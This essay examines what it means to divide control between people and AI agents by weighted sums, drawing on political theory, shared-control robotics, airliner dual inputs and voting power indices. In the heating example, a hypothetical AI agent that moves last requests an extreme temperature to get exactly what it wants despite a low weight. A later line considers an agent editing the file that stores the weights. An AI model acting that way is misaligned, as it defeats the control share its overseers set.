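# Dividing control among people and AI agents: weighted-sum models and their limits

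## What does it mean to say that control is divided in proportions?

Many outcomes depend on more than one party. For example, the driver and the software both affect where a car with driver assistance goes. People often describe this by giving each party a share of the control, with the shares adding up to the whole. The parties can now include AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. A company that relies on them might say that people keep 70% of the control and AI agents have 30%.

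Saying that people have 70% of the control could mean that they take 70 of every 100 decisions, that they hold 70% of the votes on a board, that they own 70% of the money, or that the result moves 70% of the way towards what they asked for. One of these can be true without the others. For example, people might take 70 decisions about stationery while the agents take the 30 that settle the budget.

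### The weighted sum

The simplest mathematical version of the claim is this:

outcome = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₙ·xₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here n is the number of parties, x₁ is the first party's input to the decision, and w₁ is the weight that multiplies that input. The other parties' inputs and weights are numbered the same way. No weight is below 0, and the weights add up to 1, so each can be read as a percentage. The total is a weighted sum, which means that each party's input is multiplied by its weight and the results are added.

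Suppose an office sets its temperature by a weighted average of two requests, with a weight of 0.7 for the staff and 0.3 for an AI agent that manages the building. If the staff ask for 18 °C and the agent asks for 24 °C, the heating is set to 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 24 = 19.8 °C. If the staff then ask for one degree more and the agent repeats its request, the setting rises by 0.7 of a degree. If both may ask for anything between 16 and 26 °C, the staff can change the setting by up to seven degrees and the agent by up to three. In such an office, it is accurate to say that the staff have 70% of the control over the heating.

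Weights can apply to commands, votes, goals or resources. When a driver and lane-keeping software both steer, the car follows a blend of their commands. A shareholder with 70 of a company's 100 shares casts 70 votes at the annual meeting. A family choosing a holiday counts the children's wish for a beach twice as heavily as the parents' wish for museums, and picks the place with the highest total score. Two sisters put £700 and £300 towards a car and expect to use it in that proportion.

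How the sum relates to the outcome depends on what is being added. The sum is itself the outcome only when commands are added. With votes, the outcome depends on whether the sum passes a threshold, so 51 shares may have the same effect as 70. With goals, someone calculates the sum for each option and chooses the option with the highest. With resources, the sum is the total available, and what that total is used to obtain is a separate question.

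These uses come from four unconnected literatures. Roboticists add commands, voting theorists study weighted votes, economists and philosophers of group choice weight people's goals, and writers on the long-run future infer shares of what comes later from shares of resources. No established theory joins them. The general formula describes a form common to all four, but it is not a proven result about control in any of them.

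Even the narrower study of power in networks has no common measure. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, sort its methods into six families and find no unified framework that connects them. Some methods add up an actor's ties, others measure how often an actor tips a coalition into winning, and others trace control through chains of ownership. The choice of method matters because shareholders can extend their control along such chains well beyond their direct stakes. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another has an indirect stake of only about 26% in the second company, but she controls it if a simple majority decides everything.

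### Influence, power and control

The word "control" in the 70% claim covers at least three ideas. Influence is any causal effect that a party has on an outcome, intended or not. Power is the range of outcomes that a party could bring about if it chose. Control, in the narrower sense, is a party's ability to keep an outcome in line with its goals, whatever they are and even if others resist.

In a second office, an AI agent adjusts the heating every five minutes but can only keep the temperature between 19 and 21 °C. The agent has much influence, because hardly anything else affects the temperature as much, but little power, because it cannot move the temperature outside that narrow band. The building manager has an override that could take the office anywhere from 10 to 30 °C. This gives her a lot of power, but she has no influence because she has never used it. Her control is also poor,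 because she has no thermometer and would not know when to stop if she did use the override.

A clerk who likes 20 °C and gets it every day can still have almost no control over the temperature. Keith Dowding, following Brian Barry, calls this luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying (quoted in Pansardi 2012, *Power to and power over*). Measuring people's control by how often they get what they want therefore counts luck as control.

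Political scientists have argued over the meaning of "power", "influence" and "control" since the 1950s. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl uses the three words interchangeably and defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can make B do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who makes drivers turn left therefore has some power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because they would do so anyway.

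Dahl measured A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the chance that B does something if A acts and p₂ is the chance if A does not. In his example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so the professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

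That number isn't a percentage of control, because different people's numbers can add up to more than 1. If Jones's father could do as much with a threat of his own, each man would have 0.98, for a total of 1.96. The number can also be negative, unlike a share of a whole. Dahl imagines a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn, which gives the father a kind of negative power.

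He also did not think that power over different matters could be measured on one scale. He could get each of ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police could keep about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He argued that no one can say who had more power without being ready to treat the two relationships as comparable, because no valid method combines the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the change in probability. A single figure of 70% for control over everything that a firm does would need such a method.

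Dahl's definition concerns power over people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) contrasts this with power as an ability to do or bring about something, an idea that goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes. The philosopher Peter Morriss based his account of power on ability. Parietti (2015) explains in *On the Concept of Power* that Morriss showed power over someone to be one case of the power to do something. Morriss also named the "exercise fallacy", the mistake of recognising power only where somebody visibly uses it. Someone making this mistake could overlook the power of the manager who has never used the override. Steven Lukes, a leading theorist of power over others, first resisted the idea of power as ability and later accepted it.

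Parietti objects that nearly all these definitions are circular, because saying that someone "can" do a thing already says that they have the power to do it. The same objection applies to defining power as the range of outcomes that a party could bring about. It is less of a problem for measuring power than for defining it, since one can list the temperatures that the manager could set by override without settling what "can" means.

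Morriss also warned against inferring power from resources, a mistake he called the vehicle fallacy. Dowding replies that it is not a fallacy if one measures the resources in the right way. Because of this dispute, a share of the money can't stand in for a share of the power in the 70% claim without further argument.

More recent accounts include other agents in the definition of power. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) proposed a formula, later revised in *Partners and Patients* (Kolodny, 2023), in which an agent's power is a capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some agents and despite others. If that is right, any number assigned to one agent's power also depends on other agents, and it changes when an ally leaves or an opponent gives up.

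What a percentage of control should measure depends on why we want it. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012) discusses Morriss's three reasons for having a concept of power: to know who can get things done (as Barry remarked, the CIA needs to know whom to bribe), whom to hold responsible for a result, and how much freedom a social system leaves its citizens. An unused override matters a good deal for the first purpose. It also matters for the second because, as Lukes insists, we often hold people responsible for what they failed to do.

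Weights that sum to 1 assign all control to the listed parties, but sometimes no particular party is responsible for part of an outcome. For example, housing markets in older American cities put poor and racially oppressed residents at a disadvantage. Lukes speaks of power there only where identifiable agents might have made a difference, such as landlords who discriminate or officials who neglect a problem they could remedy. Clarissa Hayward objects that this leaves out constraints that arise from many people's uncoordinated choices but that a society could still change. They disagree about whether to call such constraints power, but either way, no particular party is responsible for them.

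### What being in control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, provided that the goals would not come about anyway. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and nobody who plays the lottery honestly is in control of winning it, because they can't win reliably.

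They list four requirements for control. A party must be able to set its goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. It needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses the state of things, decides what to do and intervenes. It needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the outcome, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year both lack it. Finally, the goals of the parts that do the work must fit the goals of the whole. For example, a delivery company needs drivers who intend to arrive on time.

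In discussing requisite variety, Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If a strong heater is set never to run at full power, only the heat it delivers counts. This distinction is similar to the one between power and control in the second office.

A party needs all four, so strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. If the staff have a weight of 0.7 in the heating formula but no way to find out how warm the office is, they do not have 70% of control over the temperature, because they can influence it strongly but do not know which setting to choose.

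The same paper does treat control as a matter of degree, but the degree depends on who is in control and at what level, so there is no single scale. A delivery company sets the route and the schedule, and the driver steers the truck. Each can be fully in control of its own goals, in which case their shares overlap instead of adding up to 1. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, whereas in the weighted sum any weight one party loses must go to another. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the judges can no longer do their work, even though no AI system has begun to decide cases.

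Chin and colleagues propose a conceptual framework in which what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. The framework helps to tell whether someone is in control of something, but it gives no way to compute their share of control.

### When a percentage of control means something

The 70% figure was meaningful in the first office because the inputs were independent of each other, their effects were additive, and the weights stayed constant. These three conditions come from the arithmetic of the sum, so they apply whatever the weights are attached to.

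Independence is easy to lose. Suppose the staff look at the agent's suggestion before they make their own request, and move halfway towards it. If s is the temperature they would have asked for by themselves, their request is now 0.5s + 0.5x₂, where x₂ is the agent's suggestion. The office gets

0.7 × (0.5s + 0.5x₂) + 0.3x₂ = 0.35s + 0.65x₂

The settings still give the staff 70%, but the agent's suggestion now carries almost two thirds of the weight. A party that moves last can do better still if nothing limits what it may ask for. If the staff ask for 22 °C and the agent, having seen their request, wants 19 °C, it can ask for 12 °C, since 0.7 × 22 + 0.3 × 12 = 19. The agent gets exactly the temperature it wants with a weight of only 0.3, and it could do so whatever the staff requested. The staff could do the same to the agent if they moved last. The delivery company is a milder case. Because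 it offers a bonus for prompt arrival, the driver's choices already reflect some of the company's goals before anyone counts them as the driver's own.

Contributions are additive when their separate effects sum to the total effect. In the first office, each extra degree the staff requested raised the temperature by 0.7 of a degree, whatever the agent requested. If the heating had run only when both agreed, each could have kept the office cold but would have needed the other to warm it, so there would be no basis for attributing 70% of the warmth to the staff and 30% to the agent.

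The weights must also stay the same for as long as the claim is supposed to hold. Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as something people possess in amounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she saw power as a relation that exists only in ongoing action, so a fixed pattern of shares misdescribes it. Describing control as fixed shares is not very misleading for a heating system whose setting both sides respect, but it is more misleading when someone can change the setting. For example, an agent with permission to edit the file that stores the weights has a weight of 0.3 only as long as it doesn't change them.

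## What happens when human and machine commands are added together?

In some robots, engineers have built the weighted sum into the control software. A person steers with a joystick, a computer works out a command of its own, and the motors receive a blend of the two. Roboticists call this arrangement shared control and the usual way of combining the commands linear blending:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine

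Here u_human is the person's command, u_machine is the machine's, and u is the command that reaches the motors. The machine's weight, α, ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. If the person's command is to move a robot arm left at 10 cm per second, the machine's is to move it left at 5 cm per second, and α is 0.4, the arm moves left at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 cm per second.

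This is the same formula as for the office heating, but the office weights stayed constant. In many robots, the software recalculates α continuously as the robot moves.

### How the software sets the machine's weight

One purpose of shared control is to help people with disabilities use a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. The arm can move in many more ways than a joystick can, so steering it without help is slow. Before it can help, the software must work out what the person is reaching for.

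Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, describe a system that does this with a single camera on the robot's wrist. The software picks out the objects in view and treats the centre of each as a possible goal. It then works out the direct move towards each object and gives the object a confidence score:

c = 0.3 × (agreement between the joystick and that move) + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

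Agreement is 1 if the person pushes the joystick fully towards the object, 0 if they push at right angles to it, and −1 if directly away. The second term is largest when the gripper is close to the object. Belsare and colleagues chose the numbers 0.3 and 0.7 after a small pilot study.

Suppose the person pushes straight towards a bottle 0.2 m away, and a can stands 0.1 m away at right angles to the push. With distances in metres, the bottle scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87 and the can scores 0 + 0.7 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.63. The software therefore takes the bottle as the goal, and the machine's command is a move towards it. The higher the winning score, the higher the software sets α.

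Belsare and colleagues cap α at 0.8 because earlier studies had found that users like to stay in control and be able to correct the robot. The person's command therefore always has a weight of at least 0.2. The person can still leave the work to the machine by letting go of the joystick, which makes their command zero. The arm then moves in the direction the machine commands, at up to 80% of the commanded speed.

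With a weight of 0.2, a person who pushes left at full speed while the machine commands full speed to the right will see the arm move right at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of full speed. To reverse the arm, the person has to lower α, the machine's weight. Pushing against the machine can do this, because agreement falls from 1 to −1 and the object's score drops by 0.6. The joystick therefore affects the sum, the weights and the machine's choice of goal. Because the inputs are not independent and the weights are not constant, α does not measure each party's share of the influence.

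### Performance and the feeling of control

Belsare and colleagues tested their system on 18 people recruited on a university campus. The participants used the arm without help, with the camera-based system, and with a version that received a list of possible goals in advance. The researchers measured how long each task took and how much the participants moved the joystick, and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how helpful the robot was and how much in control they felt.

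In one task, participants put bottled drinks on a shelf while another person unloaded more onto a table. They finished faster and used the joystick less with either form of assistance than without it. They rated the camera-based system 6.1 for helpfulness, against 2.2 for steering unaided. But they rated their own control lower with the system, at 4.6 against 6.2. Ratings of control were also lower with the system in a second task, at 4.7 against 5.8, but the paper marks none of the differences in these ratings as statistically significant. With so few participants, the ratings are only a hint that people can perform better while feeling less in control.

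Three of the 18 people preferred to steer unaided in every task, even the one in which the software had a perfect list of goals. On average, these three rated their trust in unaided steering at 6.0 and in the camera-based system at 4.0.

The second task shows what happens when the software has the wrong goal. Participants had to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others, but the advance list contained only the two in front. The version that relied on the list kept steering towards one or the other with high confidence. One participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" People did significantly worse with this assistance than with none, and nobody preferred it. Belsare and colleagues credit the cap on α with letting users overcome the robot at all.

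The rule for setting α was the same whether or not the software had identified the person's goal correctly. A person with a weight of only 0.2 can get the object they want with little effort if the software has the right goal, but has to counteract the arm's movement if it has the wrong one. If control means keeping an outcome in line with one's goals, it depends at least as much on the machine's estimate of those goals as on α.

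### How two safe commands can produce a collision

Linear blending can also fail when both parties have the same goal and both know how to reach it. Suppose that a robot is heading straight for a pillar. The person steers to pass 1 m to the left of its centre, and the machine's plan is to pass 1 m to the right. Both routes are safe. If we count left as negative and set α at 0.5, the robot's sideways position is

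0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0

and it hits the pillar.

More generally, the blend takes the robot to 2α − 1 metres from the centre. If the robot needs to stay at least 0.5 m away, it collides for every α between 0.25 and 0.75. Below that range it stays close enough to the person's route to be safe, and above that range it stays close enough to the machine's. A system that gradually raises α from 0.1 to 0.8 as its confidence grows passes through the whole dangerous range.

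The office heating did not have this problem because any temperature between two comfortable ones is also comfortable. Mathematicians call a set convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. An average of two acceptable options is certain to be acceptable only if the acceptable options form a convex set. The safe routes around a pillar do not form a convex set, because the pillar blocks the routes in the middle.

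Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, worked out the conditions under which blending is the right thing to do. He assigns probabilities to the routes a robot might take and looks for the most probable route given both the machine's plan and the person's command. Suppose that the person's command, h, is the only thing the person could mean, and that the machine has a single best plan, r, with a bell curve of uncertainty around it. The best position x is then the one that maximises

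exp(−(x − h)²/2γ) × exp(−(x − r)²/2σ)

The number γ sets how loosely the robot is tied to the person's command, and σ, the variance of the machine's plan, says how much leeway there is around that plan. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

x = [σ/(σ + γ)]·h + [γ/(σ + γ)]·r

This is linear blending, with weights that add up to 1. If σ is 3 and γ is 1, the person's weight is 0.75 and the machine's is 0.25. Blending is therefore correct in the narrow case where the person can mean only one thing and the machine has only one plan worth considering.

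The pillar example violates the second assumption because there are two good plans. Trautman (2016) restates his theorems informally in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*. When there are several good routes, linear blending does not give the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. It can combine two safe commands into one that causes a collision, even when the obstacles are stationary, and it is hard to predict when this will happen. Uncertainty about the operator also causes problems, for example when the operator is distracted or a poor radio connection loses some of their commands.

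### Choosing a single plan

Trautman proposes that the software consider together the person's possible intentions, the machine's possible routes and the movements of anyone nearby. It gives each combination a probability and carries out the machine's part of the most probable one.

In the case of the pillar, suppose the machine's model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing on the right, 0.4 to passing on the left and practically 0 to going straight ahead. The person has clearly asked to go left. With γ at 1, the agreement formula multiplies the left route by 1 and the right route, which is 2 m from what the person asked for, by e^(−2) ≈ 0.14. The left route scores 0.4, the right about 0.08 and the middle practically 0, so the robot goes left. If the designers let the robot depart much further from the person's request by setting γ to 10, the right route scores about 0.49 and the robot goes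 right.

The robot avoids the pillar in both cases, but the person now gets either their whole route or none of it. Their command makes one plan more likely to be chosen, and a percentage can no longer describe how far the result moves towards what they asked for.

The method can also make better use of a late command. In one of Trautman's examples, an operator sees that a gap between obstacles is about to close and steers right, but the command arrives a second late and then the connection drops. A linear blend gives the command little weight because it is old, and follows the machine's plan through the gap, so the robot has to swerve when its own sensors detect the obstacles moving. Trautman's method still considers the route to the right, and even a weak signal from the operator is enough for the method to favour it.

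Trautman calls his method optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the joint probabilities, which he says are not known in advance. Designers have to approximate them, and the method could choose a bad plan if the approximation is poor. The 2016 paper's examples are thought experiments. Trautman reports large gains in safety and efficiency from real-world tests of a related method, but those robots drove through crowds without a human operator. The case against averaging is therefore better established than the case for his method.

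A simpler fix is to keep linear blending and add a collision safeguard, which makes the software ignore human commands that look unsafe. This would help when a driver looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel.

Trautman describes a case in which the safeguard does harm by overruling an operator who has information that the robot lacks. A crowd waiting for a lift stands between the robot and the service lift it needs to reach. The operator hears that the crowd's lift is coming, realises that the way will soon be clear and tells the robot to go straight ahead. The robot's sensors detect only the people blocking the way, so the safeguard rejects the command and the robot moves to the side of the hallway, where it gets caught at the edge of the crowd.

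This safeguard would not prevent the crash into the pillar either, since each command is safe by itself. The software would also have to check the blended command. If it predicts a collision, it must stop or follow only one of the two commands, and in either case it is no longer blending.

Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, keep a blend but give the person more weight where the robot has to choose between routes or objects. Their software adds up the probabilities of the best moves towards each possible goal, rather than the moves themselves. If the total has more than one peak, the robot has reached a decision point. During training, the software is penalized for departing from the person's command at decision points and from the machine's command elsewhere. The person therefore chooses which side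 of an obstacle to pass, and the machine does more of the precise steering afterwards.

This did better than direct control in a simulation of a robot arm reaching across a table, but the users were simulated too. Oh and colleagues point out that people change their behaviour when a machine blends its commands with theirs, so the result may not hold for real users.

### When two pilots steer at once

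The Airbus A320 airliner also combines commands, but from two people. Each pilot has a sidestick, a small joystick beside the seat. According to FlyByWire's documentation, a flight-simulator project that reproduces the aircraft, only one pilot should fly at any time. If both move their sticks, the flight computers add the two commands algebraically, up to the equivalent of one stick pushed all the way. A light comes on in front of each pilot and a voice announces "DUAL INPUT".

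Unlike linear blending, this sum gives each pilot a weight of 1. If one pilot pulls back by 60% of full travel while the other leaves the stick alone, the aircraft receives a 60% nose-up command. If the other pushes forward by 60%, the two commands cancel. If both pull back by 60%, the sum is 120%, but the limit reduces the command to 100%.

Pilots can make dual inputs without meaning to. *Dual inputs*, a review by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), cites a 2006 Airbus analysis that describes three kinds of dual input. Small accidental movements and brief corrections to the flight path generally do little harm, although a correction can cause trouble if the pilot who is flying does not know why the aircraft has moved and tries to counter it. Instinctive reactions to an unexpected event are larger and last longer.

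Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and both pilots were moving their sidesticks shortly before the impact. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected at 2:10:05. The co-pilot who was flying then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. From 2:10:51 a continuous warning signalled a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The crew did not recognise the stall or recover from it.

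The report's history of the flight first mentions simultaneous inputs at about 2:13:47, nearly three minutes after that warning began and about 40 seconds before the recordings ended. BEA's summary of the events that led to the accident lists the false airspeeds, the inappropriate control inputs and the failure to recognise the stall, but not the adding of commands.

Confusion about who was flying did arise earlier. At 2:11:37 the other co-pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority, which gave his stick sole command. The first co-pilot took priority back almost immediately without announcing it. The BEA could not explain why he did this, but treated it as a sign that the division of tasks between the two had broken down.

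Dual inputs played a larger part in an incident on 5 April 2022, when an Air France Boeing 777 from New York was approaching Paris in cloud. The co-pilot, who was flying by hand, was surprised by the bank angle and broke off the landing. The captain was then surprised by how fast the nose rose, and he pushed forward while the co-pilot was pulling back. Investigators found no fault in the flight controls, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet.

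Both pilots acted on the controls for 53 seconds. The control columns of a 777 normally move together, but a mechanism separates them if the pilots' opposing forces differ by more than about 23 kg, so that one jammed column cannot block the other. The columns were separated for 12 seconds. BEA explains that when the columns are separated, the 777 averages their positions, which is linear blending with α at 0.5. The crew regained control and made a second approach without further trouble.

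In 2014, an ATR 72 was descending towards Sydney when its airspeed suddenly rose. Both pilots tried to deal with the problem, but the captain took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot, who unknowingly pushed against him. Their opposing inputs separated the two pilots' controls and produced a manoeuvre that exceeded the aircraft's load limit, badly damaging the tail and injuring a cabin crew member.

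Air France later searched its flight data and found dual inputs, most of them brief, on 0.4 of every 1,000 Boeing 777 flights in 2022. The rate of reported cases in its Airbus fleet was similar, at 0.44. But Boeing pilots reported far fewer dual inputs, probably because their aircraft had no alarm to alert them. BEA thinks the industry underestimates how common dual inputs are.

### Handing over control instead of blending it

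Airlines try to avoid adding commands together. One pilot flies and the other monitors, and a pilot who takes over must say so. On an Airbus, the priority button on each sidestick lets a pilot cancel the other stick's input. The pilot and autopilot don't share the controls either. According to FlyByWire's documentation, the autopilot locks the sidesticks in the neutral position. If a pilot pushes hard enough, the sticks unlock, the autopilot disconnects and an alert sounds.

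The main argument for this arrangement is that pilots rely on feedback. A pilot moves the stick, observes how the aircraft responds and corrects the next movement. If someone else is also steering, the pilot can no longer tell from the response what their own movement did. Suppose one pilot pulls back by 30% and the other pushes forward by 30%. The nose stays where it is, so the first pilot pulls to 60%, and the second responds by pushing to 60%. The sum is still zero, but if either lets go, the aircraft suddenly receives a 60% command.

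A person and a machine can get into the same kind of contest, as the participants who fought the robot arm did. Unlike a second pilot, the machine receives both commands and can calculate exactly how much each contributes, so it can detect a conflict at once and reduce its own weight. The person has this information only if the machine provides it through a display, a sound or a force on the joystick. However, two pilots can tell each other what they are trying to do, whereas the robot arm's software has to infer the person's goal from how they move the joystick.

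Whether it is better to blend commands or hand over control depends on the task. If a robot arm is moving through open space towards a cup, almost any path between the two commands will work, and blending can save the person effort. But if there are two separate ways past an obstacle, either the person or the machine has to choose one.

Handing over control is also risky because the party that receives it may not be ready. Trautman's startled driver is most dangerous in a car that gives up control completely as soon as someone grabs the wheel. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected without warning, and the pilots got no message that the measured airspeeds disagreed. BEA thinks the flight director, a display that suggests how to steer, probably also influenced the co-pilot to keep the nose up, so a machine with no weight in the sum could still affect the controls through its advice. The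 co-pilots had full authority over the aircraft but had never practised flying it by hand at high altitude, and in less than a minute it was outside its safe flight limits.

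## Does a share of the votes give the same share of power?

The result of a yes-or-no vote depends only on whether the total passes a threshold, so a member with 49% of the votes can get nothing she wanted. Her weight is also often a poor measure of how frequently her vote changes the result.

Voting theorists call this arrangement a weighted voting game. Each voter has a weight, and a proposal passes if the weights of those in favour add up to at least a fixed quota. The usual notation puts the quota first, so [51; 49, 49, 2] can describe a company where three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a proposal needs 51. No shareholder can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, since even 49 + 2 = 51. All three therefore have the same power, although two of them have more than 24 times as many votes as the third.

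### Counting decisive votes

A power index measures how often a voter is decisive, meaning that the result would change if that voter alone switched sides. The two best-known indices count these cases differently.

A voter's Banzhaf index is the fraction of the other voters' possible vote combinations in which she is decisive. With n voters, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such combinations. For the shareholder with 2 votes, the other two can vote yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes or no–no. She is decisive in the two cases where they disagree, so her index is 2/4 = 50%. Each of the others also has an index of 50%.

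These figures add up to 150% because several voters can be decisive in the same vote. Dividing each figure by the total gives every shareholder a one-third share of the power. In 1946 Lionel Penrose published the idea of measuring power by how often a voter is decisive, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the other index in 1954. In their model, voters come out in favour of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The decisive voter is the one whose votes first bring the total up to the quota. With n voters there are n! possible orders, and a voter's index is the fraction of them in which she is decisive. Three shareholders can line up in 3! = 6 orders, and in this company the one who comes second is always decisive. Each comes second in two of the six, so each has an index of 1/3. The voters' Shapley–Shubik indices always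 add up to 1. The index applies the Shapley value, a general rule for dividing a joint result that also appears in attempts to share out responsibility.

The two indices do not always agree. *The Power of the Largest Player* (Kurz, 2018) gives the example of four property owners with 50%, 26%, 15% and 9% of the votes, who need a two-thirds majority. A proposal can pass only if the largest owner supports it together with either the second owner or both of the small ones. The Banzhaf index divides the power 50:30:10:10, and the Shapley–Shubik index divides it roughly 58:25:8:8. Both give the third and fourth owners equal power, because swapping one for the other never changes whether a proposal passes. Two less common indices give 40:20:20:20 and 100:0:0:0. Each index uses a different idea of power, so we cannot tell which is right from the owners' votes alone.

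### Votes without power in Nassau County

Banzhaf wanted to show that the board of Nassau County, New York, was unfair. By his account, the six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 16 of the 30 to pass.

Any two of the three largest members had at least the 16 votes needed to pass a measure. One large member and all three small ones had at most 9 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 14. The members for Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach, who had five votes between them, could therefore never change a result. Banzhaf counted 48 cases in which some member was decisive, 16 for each of the three large members and none for the others. He objected that places with about 16% of the population had no power.

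Banzhaf appears to have had the quota wrong, however. The town of Hempstead had originally been due 24 votes out of 36, and the county cut its allotment to 18 but left the majority at 19. With a quota of 19, the two Hempstead members cannot pass a proposal without help, and the count comes out differently:

| Member | Votes | Share of power, quota 16 | Share of power, quota 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
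| Hempstead, first member | 9 | 33% | 30% |
| Hempstead, second member | 9 | 33% | 30% |
| North Hempstead | 7 | 33% | 18% |
| Oyster Bay | 3 | 0% | 18% |
| Glen Cove | 1 | 0% | 2% |
| Long Beach | 1 | 0% | 2% |

Raising the quota by three votes takes Oyster Bay from no power to as much as North Hempstead, which has more than twice its votes. Banzhaf was still right that a member's share of the votes can differ from its share of the power, but who has power also depends on the quota.

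A New York court did rule against the county's system in 1968, but on different grounds. The court objected that Hempstead had most of the population but not most of the votes. Litigation continued for about 25 years, until the county gave up weighted voting.

### Power in the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives each member country votes according to its financial contribution. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) calculates how much power those votes gave 188 countries in March 2025. It uses an index that Dan Felsenthal proposed in 2016. The index assumes that only the smallest possible winning groups form, that each of these is equally likely, and that the members of a group share its power equally.

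On the Board of Governors, where every country votes for itself, at least nine countries must vote together to reach 50% of the votes. The United States, Japan, China and Germany belong to every winning group of nine, so each has 1/9 of the power. The United States has no more power than Japan, despite having well over twice as many votes. The six largest countries together have 66% of the power, and 111 countries have none.

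A smaller Executive Board takes the daily decisions. Its 25 directors mostly represent groups of countries, and seven directors can be enough to win. These groupings change the distribution considerably. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues found that only 38 countries have any power there under the 50% rule:

| Country | Votes | Governors, 50% quota | Executive Board, 50% quota | Governors, 85% quota |
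|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 11.1% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Japan | 309,657 | 11.1% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| France | 203,003 | 10.8% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Canada | 111,691 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Singapore | 40,371 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Guatemala | 5,738 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.01% |

Guatemala has more power than Canada on the Executive Board because it belongs to the same group as Spain and Mexico, whose combined votes are more useful to a small winning coalition.

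The last column shows a weakness of the index. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States, with about 16.5%, is the only country that can block them on its own. Felsenthal's index still gives it the same power as Singapore, because both belong to all the smallest winning groups.

*Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) extends the Penrose–Banzhaf approach to choices among more than two options. It measures how often a random change in one voter's ranking of the candidates would change the winner, on a scale from 0 for a voter who never matters to 1 for a dictator. The paper applies this measure to the election of the IMF's Managing Director from three candidates, where the candidate with the most votes wins. The United States scores about 0.70 with 16.47% of the votes, and Japan about 0.20 with 6.13%. On this measure, the United States has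 about three and a half times Japan's influence, while Felsenthal's index rates them equal.

### One person and sixty AI agents

Suppose a person has 40 votes on a board, 60 AI agents have 1 vote each, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The agents hold 60% of the votes, but their share of the power depends on how similarly they vote.

The person is decisive if the agents cannot pass the proposal alone but can pass it with her help. This happens when K, the number of agents in favour, is between 11 and 50. Suppose that each agent votes as if it tossed a fair coin, independently of the others. Then C(60, k) of the 2⁶⁰ equally likely patterns have exactly k agents in favour, where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 60. The chance that the person is not decisive is

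P(K ≤ 10) + P(K ≥ 51)

= [C(60, 0) + … + C(60, 10)] / 2⁶⁰ + [C(60, 51) + … + C(60, 60)] / 2⁶⁰

≈ 0.000000081 + 0.000000015

≈ 0.000000096

Sixty coin flips nearly always produce around 30 heads, so the agents' votes almost cancel out and her 40 votes decide the outcome. Her vote fails to matter about once in ten million votes, and each agent is decisive about once in 15 million.

Now suppose that the agents are copies of one model and always vote alike, so they act as a single voter with 60 votes. If they are in favour, the proposal passes without the person, and if they are against, her 40 votes are not enough. She is never decisive, so she has no power, although she had almost all of it before with the same weights and quota.

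Between these extremes, the agents could run on a few different models. If copies of the same model vote alike, and the different models vote independently of each other, the person's power depends on the number of models:

| The 60 agents | How often the person is decisive |
|---|---|
| 60 independent voters | over 99.9999% |
| 3 models with 20 copies each | 75% |
| 2 models with 30 copies each | 50% |
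| 1 model with 60 copies | 0% |

With two models, the board is [51; 40, 30, 30]. Any two of the three blocs can win together, just as in the company with 49, 49 and 2 votes.

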